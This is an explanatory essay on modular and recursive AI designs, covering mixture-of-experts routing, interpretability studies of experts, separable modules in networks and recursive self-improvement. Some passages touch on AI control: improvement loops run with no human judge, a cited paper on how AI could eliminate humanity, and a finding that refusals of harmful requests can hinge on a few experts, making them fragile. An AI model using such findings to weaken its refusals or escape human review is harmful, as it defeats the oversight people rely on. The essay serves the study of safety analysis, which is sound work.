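# Modular and recursive designs for more capable AI, and what they mean for safety analysis

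## What modular and recursive designs are, and what safety analysis asks of them

Modular and recursive designs are alternatives to the standard large language model, which is a single neural network that each piece of text passes through once. A modular design divides the work among parts. A recursive design feeds a system's output back into its own computation, code or training, or into the making of its successor. Engineers pursue both hoping to get more capability for the same money or effort. Both also change what a safety researcher has to examine, because the system may have more clearly separated parts or may change before the study ends.

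### How a dense transformer produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors using arithmetic whose constants are the model's parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps, over a very large body of text, until the model predicts the next token well. One trip through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts another pass, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred passes.

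Most current language models are transformers. In the classical form, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay it out, each layer has two components. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a later pronoun. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector; each adds its result to it. If h₀ stands for the input vectors and hₙ for the vectors after layer n, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

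hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ).

This running sum is the residual stream, and every component reads from it and writes to it.

In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token, so a comma takes as much arithmetic as the deciding digit of a sum. Each pass also runs through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, allows more sequential steps. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so an intermediate result can return to the first layer. People can also read this text, but it may not reflect what actually drove the answer.

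A scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls it a "harness". The survey counts a model running in a loop with tools and memory as an agent, but not a bare model that runs once. The scaffold consists of ordinary text and code, which both people and the agent itself can inspect and edit.

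### What makes a design modular

The most useful definition of modularity comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose cubicle partitions within each room insulate badly. If the temperature at first varies from cubicle to cubicle, a few hours later each room has settled to one temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

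Simon drew two propositions from this. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. He also expressed the idea mathematically, using a table of the rates at which heat flows between every pair of cubicles, with the cubicles grouped by room. The large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small number ε. How many systems qualify depends on how small ε has to be, so modularity is a matter of degree. In what follows, a module is a part that people can study, replace or remove with limited effect on the rest.

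Simon also explained why such systems are easier to build and improve. Opening a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average by blind search. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, it takes about five hundred. The entire reduction comes from feedback on one part at a time, so it disappears if nobody can tell whether an individual part is right.

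Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, found the assumption that real systems nearly separate into parts a little optimistic, because the links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are therefore hard to predict in general. Simon himself made an exception for consumption in an economy, which connects strongly to most other sectors. The residual stream of a transformer looks like a similar exception, since every component uses it. This does not settle whether a transformer is modular, because a component may respond strongly to only a little of what the others have written to the stream, but it does make the boxes in an architecture diagram poor evidence of modularity.

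Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, compare neural networks with software. Programmers can reason about one component of a program because it interacts with the others through a defined interface with a known contract. Layers and attention modules divide a network structurally, but it remains unclear whether those divisions correspond to meaningful units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states more bluntly, in a section heading, that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components.

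One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a pattern in the network's internal numbers that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. A network can store three features in two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. A reading of one feature then also includes minus half the strength of each of the other two, which does little harm as long as the three seldom occur together. Superposition makes the network harder to study because single neurons serve several unrelated functions.

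A network with superposition can still have modules, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Suppose one function uses the sum of two neurons and another uses their difference. Both neurons serve both functions, so neither neuron is specialised. But the sum and difference directions are at right angles, so deleting one leaves the other intact. These directions are modules, rotated away from the individual neurons. Saha and colleagues distinguish modules that occupy separate neurons, modules that a rotation would reveal, and modules that need a more general linear transformation. For all three kinds, they use a test from the study of brain damage, in which removing the first part must harm one function and spare the other, and removing the second must do the reverse.

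### What makes a design recursive

"Recursive" covers at least five arrangements, which differ in where the output goes.

| The output returns to | What happens | What has changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same layers | Vectors leaving a block of layers enter the same block again before the model emits a token | Nothing |
| A new call of the model | The model writes a sub-question and a fresh run of the model answers it | Nothing, unless the scaffold stores the result |
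| The agent's code | The agent edits the prompts, tools or control code around the model | The scaffold |
| The training data | The model's own outputs, usually after some selection, become training examples | The parameters |
| The design of the successor | AI systems write code, run experiments or propose designs for the next model | The next model, and possibly the research process |

Looped layers and repeated calls let a system compute for longer, but they need not produce any lasting change. The other three do produce changes that persist, but persistence is not enough for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the system or process that produces its next improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a workable test, which is whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about. An agent that rewrites the code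 it will use to make its next rewrite passes this test, while one that only stores a solved problem does not. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction between updates that merely carry over into later interactions and updates to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit further updates.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky later reserved the term for gains in the capacity to improve, not for gains at a particular task.

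People use "recursive self-improvement" in two distinct senses. In the loose sense, AI helps to build AI. In the strict sense, the improving process itself improves, round after round, with no human direction. A system can meet either of these strict conditions without the other. A program that tunes a model's training settings overnight may run with no person present and never alter its own method. A team that uses a coding assistant to write a better coding assistant has a feedback loop, but people choose the goals and accept the changes. The strict sense does not require a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many agents, people, tests and computers, and that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

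Loose recursion is already routine. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list automated tuning of training settings, automated search over network architectures and AI-assisted chip design as weak loops already in use. Laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. Yet Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The recursive label sometimes covers much less than a reader would expect. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes its use for software agents whose model stays frozen while only an external artifact improves, which can amount to no more than a better set of prompts.

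Some disagreements about recursive self-improvement arise because people use the term in different senses. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, calls the idea of AI systems generating ever better ones by themselves "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This counts against a very demanding version of the strict sense, but not against the loose one. It also matters less for definitions like that of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which allow continued reliance on human infrastructure. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, argues that handing the development of successors to AI without practical human control is a bad idea, but that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice, and rules aimed at the first should not cover the second.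 The distinction seems right, although a laboratory could move gradually from one to the other.

### Why a larger dense model may not be enough

The clearest motive for these designs is to reduce the cost of running a model. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a dense model ten times larger needs about ten times as much computation for every token, even trivial ones. Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between memory and processors can also become the main expense as models grow.

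Serial computation is a separate limit. Some problems consist of steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Widening a network doesn't help with these problems, because it adds parallel computation without adding layers. The designer can instead add layers, reuse existing ones, or let the model write down its intermediate results and read them back.

Specialisation is appealing because parts that each handle one kind of work might do it better, and a team could update one part without disturbing the rest. It is less clear how much of this present systems achieve. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's collectives of AI agents is often superficial, with the same general model given different prompts, and that the gains often come from agents working in parallel.

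The last motive is the amount of labour that research requires. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training people takes years, but if software could do a researcher's work, a laboratory with enough computers could multiply its research staff by 18 in hours or weeks, though experiments would still take time to run.

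None of the four motives is about safety. If a modular or recursive design is easier to inspect, that is a by-product, and someone has to check for it separately.

### Interpretability, oversight and four questions

Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a behaviour. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Chen and colleagues sort improvement loops by who does the judging. A person may review each change, audit the outcomes of an automatic evaluator (the test, metric or judge that decides whether to keep a proposed change), or be absent. Interpretability can support oversight but does not guarantee it. Barez and colleagues warn that even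 correctly identifying a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

Four questions help to judge how a design affects both. A small program that prepares electricity bills illustrates them. One function reads the meter, a second multiplies the consumption by the price, a third adds tax and a fourth prints the bill.

One question for safety analysis is whether a design has a bounded unit to study. A tester can run the pricing function alone, give it 300 units at 20 cents and expect 60 euros, because nothing elsewhere in the program affects the result. In a neural network, the boundaries of a unit are hard to find. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) remarks that the literature on modularity establishes the advantages of such units but leaves open how to identify them.

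*Can people read what passes between the units?* Here the pricing function passes on a single number, which a log can record. Attention modules and MLPs exchange long vectors with no labels. Models that call one another usually exchange text, which is far easier to read, but readable messages can still mislead. If the printing function takes its total from a hidden variable instead, the log will show 60 euros but the customer's bill will show a different amount.

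Safety analysis needs a system to stay the same long enough for a finding to hold. If an automatic update rewrites the pricing function every night, Monday's test covers only Monday's version. Recursive designs that change code or parameters have this problem, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists the precautions they require: evaluation on held-out tasks, repeated regression tests, isolation of versions and the ability to roll back. These all take time, and analyzing a network's internals generally takes longer than running a test.

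Safety analysis requires that findings about the parts carry over to the whole. They may not, even when each part passes its own tests. If a pricing function returns its answer in cents and a tax function expects euros, the bill comes out a hundred times too high. Lee and colleagues propose a formal version of this requirement for neural networks that classify inputs. The recombined parts must agree with the original network almost everywhere near its decision boundary, where a tiny change of input flips the answer. The parts must also differ from one another, and each must be smaller than the original, since otherwise a copy of the network would qualify. On this view, average accuracy is too weak a standard, because two networks can have the same accuracy and still disagree near the boundary.

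A design can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, an agent's scaffold has named functions and messages in plain language, so it does about as well as a design can on the first two questions. But if the agent rewrites the scaffold after every task, a reviewer may fully understand each version only after the agent has replaced it.

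## Mixture-of-experts models: routing each token to a few sub-networks

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a transformer in which several smaller networks, called experts, replace the single MLP in some or all layers. The attention modules are unchanged. For each token, a small learned function called the router picks a few experts to run. Such a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token, so it can grow without a matching rise in computation.

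### One layer, step by step

Suppose that a layer has N experts and that x is a token's vector as it reaches the layer. The computation, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee set it out in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), comes down to four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives a score sᵢ for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the others.
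3. A function called softmax turns the k scores into positive weights that add up to one: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the chosen experts.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

The layer's output is y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the k chosen experts. The model then adds y to the residual stream, as it would the output of an MLP. Some designs apply the softmax to all N scores before dropping any, so the remaining weights add up to less than one.

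Suppose a layer has 64 experts and k = 4, and the four highest scores for some token are 2.0 for expert 7, 1.5 for expert 19, 1.0 for expert 40 and 0.5 for expert 58. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 16.24. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. The layer's output is 0.455 times the output of expert 7, plus 0.276 times the output of expert 19, and so on. The other 60 experts do not run for this token. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which makes a new selection.

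A layer that routes each token to 4 of 64 experts has 635,376 possible combinations, and two such layers in a row have more than 400 billion. This makes it harder to treat an expert as a module. An expert has a definite boundary in the code, and anyone with access to the model can log when the router picks it, but the layer adds a blend of four experts' outputs to the residual stream. It is not obvious whether a researcher should study the expert, the combination, or the path a token takes through several layers.

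### Keeping all the experts in use

Without a correction during training, the router tends to send tokens to a few experts and rarely use the rest, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde note in *RouterInterp* (2026). An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training, becomes more useful and so gets higher scores from the router, which bring it still more tokens. The others stay undertrained, and the model takes up memory for parameters it hardly uses.

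The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, write out the standard load-balancing term:

L_aux = α N Σₑ fₑ Pₑ.

Here fₑ is the fraction of a batch that the router sends to expert e, Pₑ is the average probability it assigns to that expert across the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in their experiments). Because fₑ comes from counting tokens, training cannot adjust it smoothly, but Pₑ changes smoothly with the router's parameters. If a router picks one of 64 experts per token and spreads the tokens evenly, every fₑ and Pₑ is 1/64 and the penalty is 0.01. If it sends every token to the same expert with full confidence, the penalty is 0.64.

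The load-balancing term rewards even use of the experts regardless of what each one learns to do, which can work against specialisation by subject. When a small batch happens to contain mostly legal text, the term still pushes the router to spread it over all the experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the term pushes the router to ignore whatever the token vectors in a batch have in common, which in a small batch may well be the subject. They connect this with an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic. They did not see the router ignoring what the vectors share in some newer models that balance the load without this term.

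Two variants of the basic layer are common. The first adds a shared expert that processes every token alongside the experts the router picks. Designers hope it will learn what all text requires, leaving the other experts free to specialise. The second, called fine-grained, splits each expert into smaller ones and uses proportionally more of them for each token, so the arithmetic per token stays the same. Choosing 4 of 64 experts allows 635,376 combinations, while splitting each expert in half and choosing 8 of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion.

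*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both variants across more than 300 trained models. With compute held fixed, finer experts lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) up to a point and then raised it. The best experts had an inner width of about a sixth of the model's vector width, compared with four times the vector width in a conventional MLP. When the load was poorly balanced, the best expert size was larger. One shared expert was usually better than none or many.

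### What the design buys at equal compute

Tian and colleagues also increased the number of experts from 2 to 256 while holding the computation per token constant, which lowered the share of experts active for each token from 100% to 0.8%. At every training budget they tried, the loss fell as this share fell.

They express the gain as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs. To check their predictions, they trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which about 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both models on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model had a slightly lower final loss and slightly better benchmark results, using less than a seventh of the compute.

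That is a large reduction in compute, but it comes from one pair of fairly small models, and the team works for Ant Group, which builds its own MoE models. The MoE model also needs enough memory to hold all 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the dense model has. According to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), MoE models can beat dense ones even when memory or total parameters are limited, so the extra memory does not necessarily cancel the advantage.

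It is harder to judge how far the sevenfold figure applies to other designs. Tian and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and assumed that the effects were largely independent. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that the effects of active size, number of active experts and proportion of shared experts often depend on one another and are not always monotonic. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that most studies also keep the rest of the network fixed.

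Researchers also disagree about how the benefit of routing changes with scale. Clark and colleagues (2022) found diminishing returns from routing as models grew, whereas Tian and colleagues found that the leverage increased with the compute budget. The usual formula for loss is roughly a·C⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute. If experts only reduce the constant a, an MoE model saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. For that multiple to grow, as Tian and colleagues found, experts must also increase the exponent b. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant. Tian and colleagues fitted their curves on budgets far below those of the largest models, so the growing advantage is an extrapolation at that scale.

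### Which models use it

Many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use this design. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active for each token, just under 5%. Mistral AI's previous large model, announced in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), had 675 billion in total and 41 billion active, or about 6%. The much smaller model in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* has 128 experts and uses 4 for each token, activating 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters. DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use experts. Some small models are still dense, including the three smallest in the Mistral 3 family, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

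Much less is public about closed models. Chaudhari and colleagues list Google's Gemini among the models that use experts, but that label doesn't give the number of experts, the fraction that is active, or whether some are shared. The interpretability studies below all used models with public weights, most of them small. Outsiders cannot check whether the results hold for the closed models that most people use.

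### Are experts easier to interpret than dense layers?

In theory, superposition should be less of a problem in experts, because features in different experts cannot interfere with each other if only one of those experts runs. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with toy networks that had to compress and reconstruct a list of up to 100 artificial features. With the total number of parameters held equal, the dense network packed more features into each dimension than the mixture-of-experts networks did, and the number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed with many experts. Some of the extra clarity therefore came with worse performance, at least in the toy setting.

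Herbst and colleagues compared experts with dense layers in 12 real language models. They picked 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept from the activity of between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has something close to a dedicated neuron for that concept. Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as large groups, while single neurons in dense layers did much worse. OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, scored higher on this test than a dense model from the same family with 7 billion. Sparser routing was associated with more dedicated neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

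The size of this gap is open to doubt. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and, in the MoE models, from any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best result comes from 1,024 candidates, while a dense model offers one candidate per layer. They also deliberately tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, because an expert receives no other tokens in normal use. The router had therefore already done some of the sorting, so the comparison measures the expert and its router together and does not isolate how tangled the neurons are.

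They next analyzed whole experts. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert had changed the residual stream most and asked for a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found.

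The descriptions were narrower than subjects such as "biology" or "law". One expert completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a third produced rules terms from role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in small tasks. They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router did not select it at all in 80% of cases.

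### Do experts specialise by topic?

The evidence for topic specialisation comes largely from developers' own reports. DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE, for instance, use noticeably different experts on texts from different fields. Lasy and colleagues also cite some multilingual models whose experts respond mainly to particular languages, and a model that kept most of its ability to write code after one group removed half of its experts.

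Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found nearly the opposite. They grouped the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice test into nine domains and compared the experts that three models relied on most in each domain. The overlap between two domains, measured as the number of experts common to both divided by the number that appear in either, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, which selects 8 experts, two domains typically share seven or all eight. They call this group a "standing committee" and report that its members handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less active experts handle specialised knowledge. The committee appeared even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has two shared experts for common work.

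However, they normally measure the routing only at the last token of each question. The last token of a multiple-choice question may look much the same in chemistry as in law, which would inflate the overlap. In support of this worry, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts with different meanings could use nearly identical experts while the model processed them and different experts once it began generating text. A standing committee at the end of the question therefore does not show that the same experts dominate the answer.

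Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also give a general reason not to assume that experts specialize by topic. Because the router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts, which they confirmed in five models. Routing thus reflects how the model arranges its internal vectors, which need not match the topics people would use. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts whether the text was about everyday life or programming, and the choices differed more in later layers. If this explanation is right, explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining the vectors, which remains an open problem in dense models too.

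### RouterInterp

Lasy and colleagues tackled that problem by first breaking the vectors into features. Text contains many more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They contrast domain specialisation, where an expert's categories are related, as anatomy and diseases are, with "superposed specialisation", where they are unrelated. Unrelated categories may even work better, because they seldom occur together and so interfere little with each other.

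Lasy and colleagues found the features using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry ideally stands for one recognisable thing. The dictionary had 32,768 entries for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they ranked the features by how much they estimated that removing each one would lower the expert's score relative to the cut-off for selection.

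They then took the 20 features that mattered most for each expert, wrote a short description of each, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, so experts have some coherence but are closer to a random assortment than to a single domain. These counts depend on how finely the descriptions are divided, and a broad field like medicine could reasonably occupy several clusters. A separate check on gpt-oss-20b avoids this problem by using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources of scientific, legal, web and other text. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total, although a few had strong preferences.

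RouterInterp itself turns the features into explanations. For each of an expert's 45 most important features, a language model compares passages where the feature is active and the router chose the expert with passages where the feature is active but the router did not. It then writes one description of when the router selects the expert. A second model uses this description to judge which of 100 passages involve the expert, when 15 of them do. The table gives the average F1 scores.

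| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answering "active") | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages where the expert has most effect, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for bruises and other injuries, to programming and scientific notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. These have no topic in common, which may be why earlier attempts to assign each expert a single topic had little success.

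The method improves on the alternatives, but its explanations remain partial. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, only 47% of the passages that the second model marked as active were active, and it found 64% of the active passages. Results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. The features predicted routing worst in the layer of gpt-oss-20b that the autoencoder reconstructed worst. Two people who labelled 150 examples agreed with the automatic judge about as often as with each other, which supports the scoring. However, Lasy and colleagues studied only two models, neither close in size to the largest.

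Most of the difference between their scores and the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report comes from the tests. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "active" would already score 0.67, and they drew the positive passages from the expert's strongest activity. Both results can be right, because a description may fit the occasions on which an expert has most effect and leave out many others on which the router selects it. These omissions matter for a safety audit because the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be rare.

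### What this means for studying and changing a model

On the evidence so far, routing gives researchers a short record of which experts were used at each step, which a dense layer does not provide. This record may also help with monitoring. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers were less confident on text with shuffled or reversed words, which suggests a way to flag unusual input that takes little computation, although scrambled text is a far cruder anomaly than a deceptive request. The record does not explain what the experts computed, since they still exchange unlabelled vectors through the residual stream.

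Removing experts gives stronger evidence than observing them, if researchers also test what else changes. If a model can still write code with only half its experts, the other half were largely unnecessary for code. The remaining half may still do other things, and Lasy and colleagues make the same point about experts that respond to a particular language. Saha and colleagues use a stricter, two-way removal test.

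Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that a model's refusals of harmful requests can depend on a small set of experts. This dependence helps auditors diagnose a failure, but it also makes the refusals fragile.

If single experts handle too many different things to be studied individually, researchers could study the combinations the router picks or paths through several layers, as Lasy and colleagues suggest, though the number of possibilities is enormous. Researchers could also use many more experts, so that each covers less. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which this made routing easier to interpret, but with more experts than is compute-efficient. Ordinary MoE training rewards accurate prediction and an even load, but doesn't require an expert to have one job or to be removable, unlike designs that train experts independently or build in removable modules from the start.

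## Separable parts inside a network: finding them and training for them

Researchers have tried two other ways to get parts that separate more cleanly than ordinary experts do. Some search trained networks for modules that nobody designed. Others change the training so that a chosen kind of knowledge ends up in a known place. Both groups check their results mainly by deleting the candidate part and measuring which abilities disappear and which survive.

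### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues distinguish three kinds of module, which form a series of levels. A layer of two neurons, n₁ and n₂, is enough to show this. Suppose the layer holds a number a = 3 for one task and b = 1 for another, and later layers read both numbers.

| Level | What the neurons hold | How later layers read a and b | Effect of setting one neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
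| Separate neurons | n₁ = a = 3, n₂ = b = 1 | a = n₁, b = n₂ | Each removal destroys one number and spares the other |
| Rotation | n₁ = a + b = 4, n₂ = a − b = 2 | a = (n₁ + n₂)/2, b = (n₁ − n₂)/2 | Either removal corrupts both numbers |
| Linear map | n₁ = a + b = 4, n₂ = b = 1 | a = n₁ − n₂, b = n₂ | Removing n₁ corrupts only a, but removing n₂ corrupts both |

In the middle row, turning the coordinate axes by 45 degrees gives each number its own axis. In the bottom row, the directions for a and b are only 45 degrees apart. A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot align them with perpendicular axes, but a linear map that also stretches and shears can. If we take n₁ − n₂ as a new coordinate, set it to zero and convert back, both neurons end up at 1, which later layers read as a = 0 with b still 1.

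The levels are nested, because anything that separates neuron by neuron also separates under a rotation, and anything that separates under a rotation also separates under a linear map. An unrestricted linear map could separate even two nearly identical directions by magnifying the difference between them. Saha and colleagues therefore restrict the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, although it still reached about 10,000 in some runs on an image model.

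They score a separation with a "double dissociation index". They remove each part in turn and measure the drop in accuracy on both tasks. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops. If removing the parts lowers accuracy by 40 and 50 percentage points on their own tasks, and by 5 and 10 points on the other task, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The index approaches 1 for a perfect separation, and negative results count as 0.

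The removal experiments used small recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, with 256 neurons each. The networks learned 11 tasks from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, or reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues trained some networks with the softplus activation function (the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its input) and others with tanh. Both kinds solved every task with more than 95% accuracy, but this routine engineering choice determined whether the modules were visible in the neurons. For the two example tasks above, the softplus networks scored 0.59 when the parts were groups of neurons, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a linear map. The tanh networks scored 0.00, 0.37 and 0.47.

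In another experiment, a network received both motion and colour signals and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Only a linear map separated the two functions. Removing the 15-dimensional part for motion lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. Saha and colleagues also found a single direction that explained 77% of the variation in the motion signal, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percent. Information can be present along a direction without the network depending on it, so any probe that only detects a concept calls for caution.

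For the recurrent networks at least, the controls make it unlikely that the learned maps are so flexible that they create modules where none exist. On the motion and colour task, learned maps scored 0.261 on average, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010. Pairs of tasks that share part of their computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

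The evidence for language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues removed parts only from the recurrent networks, although the abstract describes grammar and meaning as separating under removal. For language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they tested whether they could use one set of directions to find sentences with the same grammar and another to find paraphrases. On the grammar test, a score of 0 means that both sets do equally well, and 1 means that only the grammar directions succeed. One model scored 0.33 when they only regrouped neurons, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.94 after a linear map. The two kinds of information evidently lie in different directions, but as the motion experiment showed, this doesn't establish that the model uses them separately.

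### Looking for modules in the wiring

An older approach looks for modules in a network's weights, the parameters that set how strongly one neuron affects another. In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues called a network clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups. This is close to Simon's near decomposability, with weights in place of heat flows. In 2025, Satvik Golechha and colleagues turned the measure into a training penalty. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) recounts that the penalty produced separate clusters, but that these were not reliably more specialised by task than clusters in ordinary networks.

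Ordinary training seldom produces clusters of neurons, even when the task divides into independent parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) used a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, on a task where each output depended on only one input. To count the network's clusters, they compared the incoming weights of every pair of neurons and used these similarities to build a graph Laplacian, a matrix with one eigenvalue near zero for each cluster. A network that kept the four channels separate would have four such eigenvalues.

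Networks trained without noise did not show four clusters. Far more solutions mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later than keep them apart throughout, so training is likely to end up with one that mixes. Adding random noise of constant size to the neurons made no difference, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four clear clusters. For a network with one hidden layer, the extra error from the noise is

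ΔL = σ² Σⱼᵢ Wⱼᵢ² |hᵢ|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise, hᵢ is the activity of hidden neuron i and Wⱼᵢ is its weight to output j. With constant noise, α is 0 and only the squared weights remain. Their sum stays the same under any rotation of the hidden layer, so mixing has no cost. With α = 1 or 2, the error is largest when a neuron is both very active and strongly connected, and training then favours neurons that respond to a single input.

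Stronger noise made the wiring more modular but the predictions worse. Qian and colleagues also found that the number of training examples required grows exponentially with the number of independent channels in the task, so it is hard to imagine the method working at the scale of a language model. Their result also implies that poor clusterability, the older measure, is weak evidence that a network has no modules, because a network that mixes its inputs and later unmixes them may have modules at the level of rotations even though its weights look tangled.

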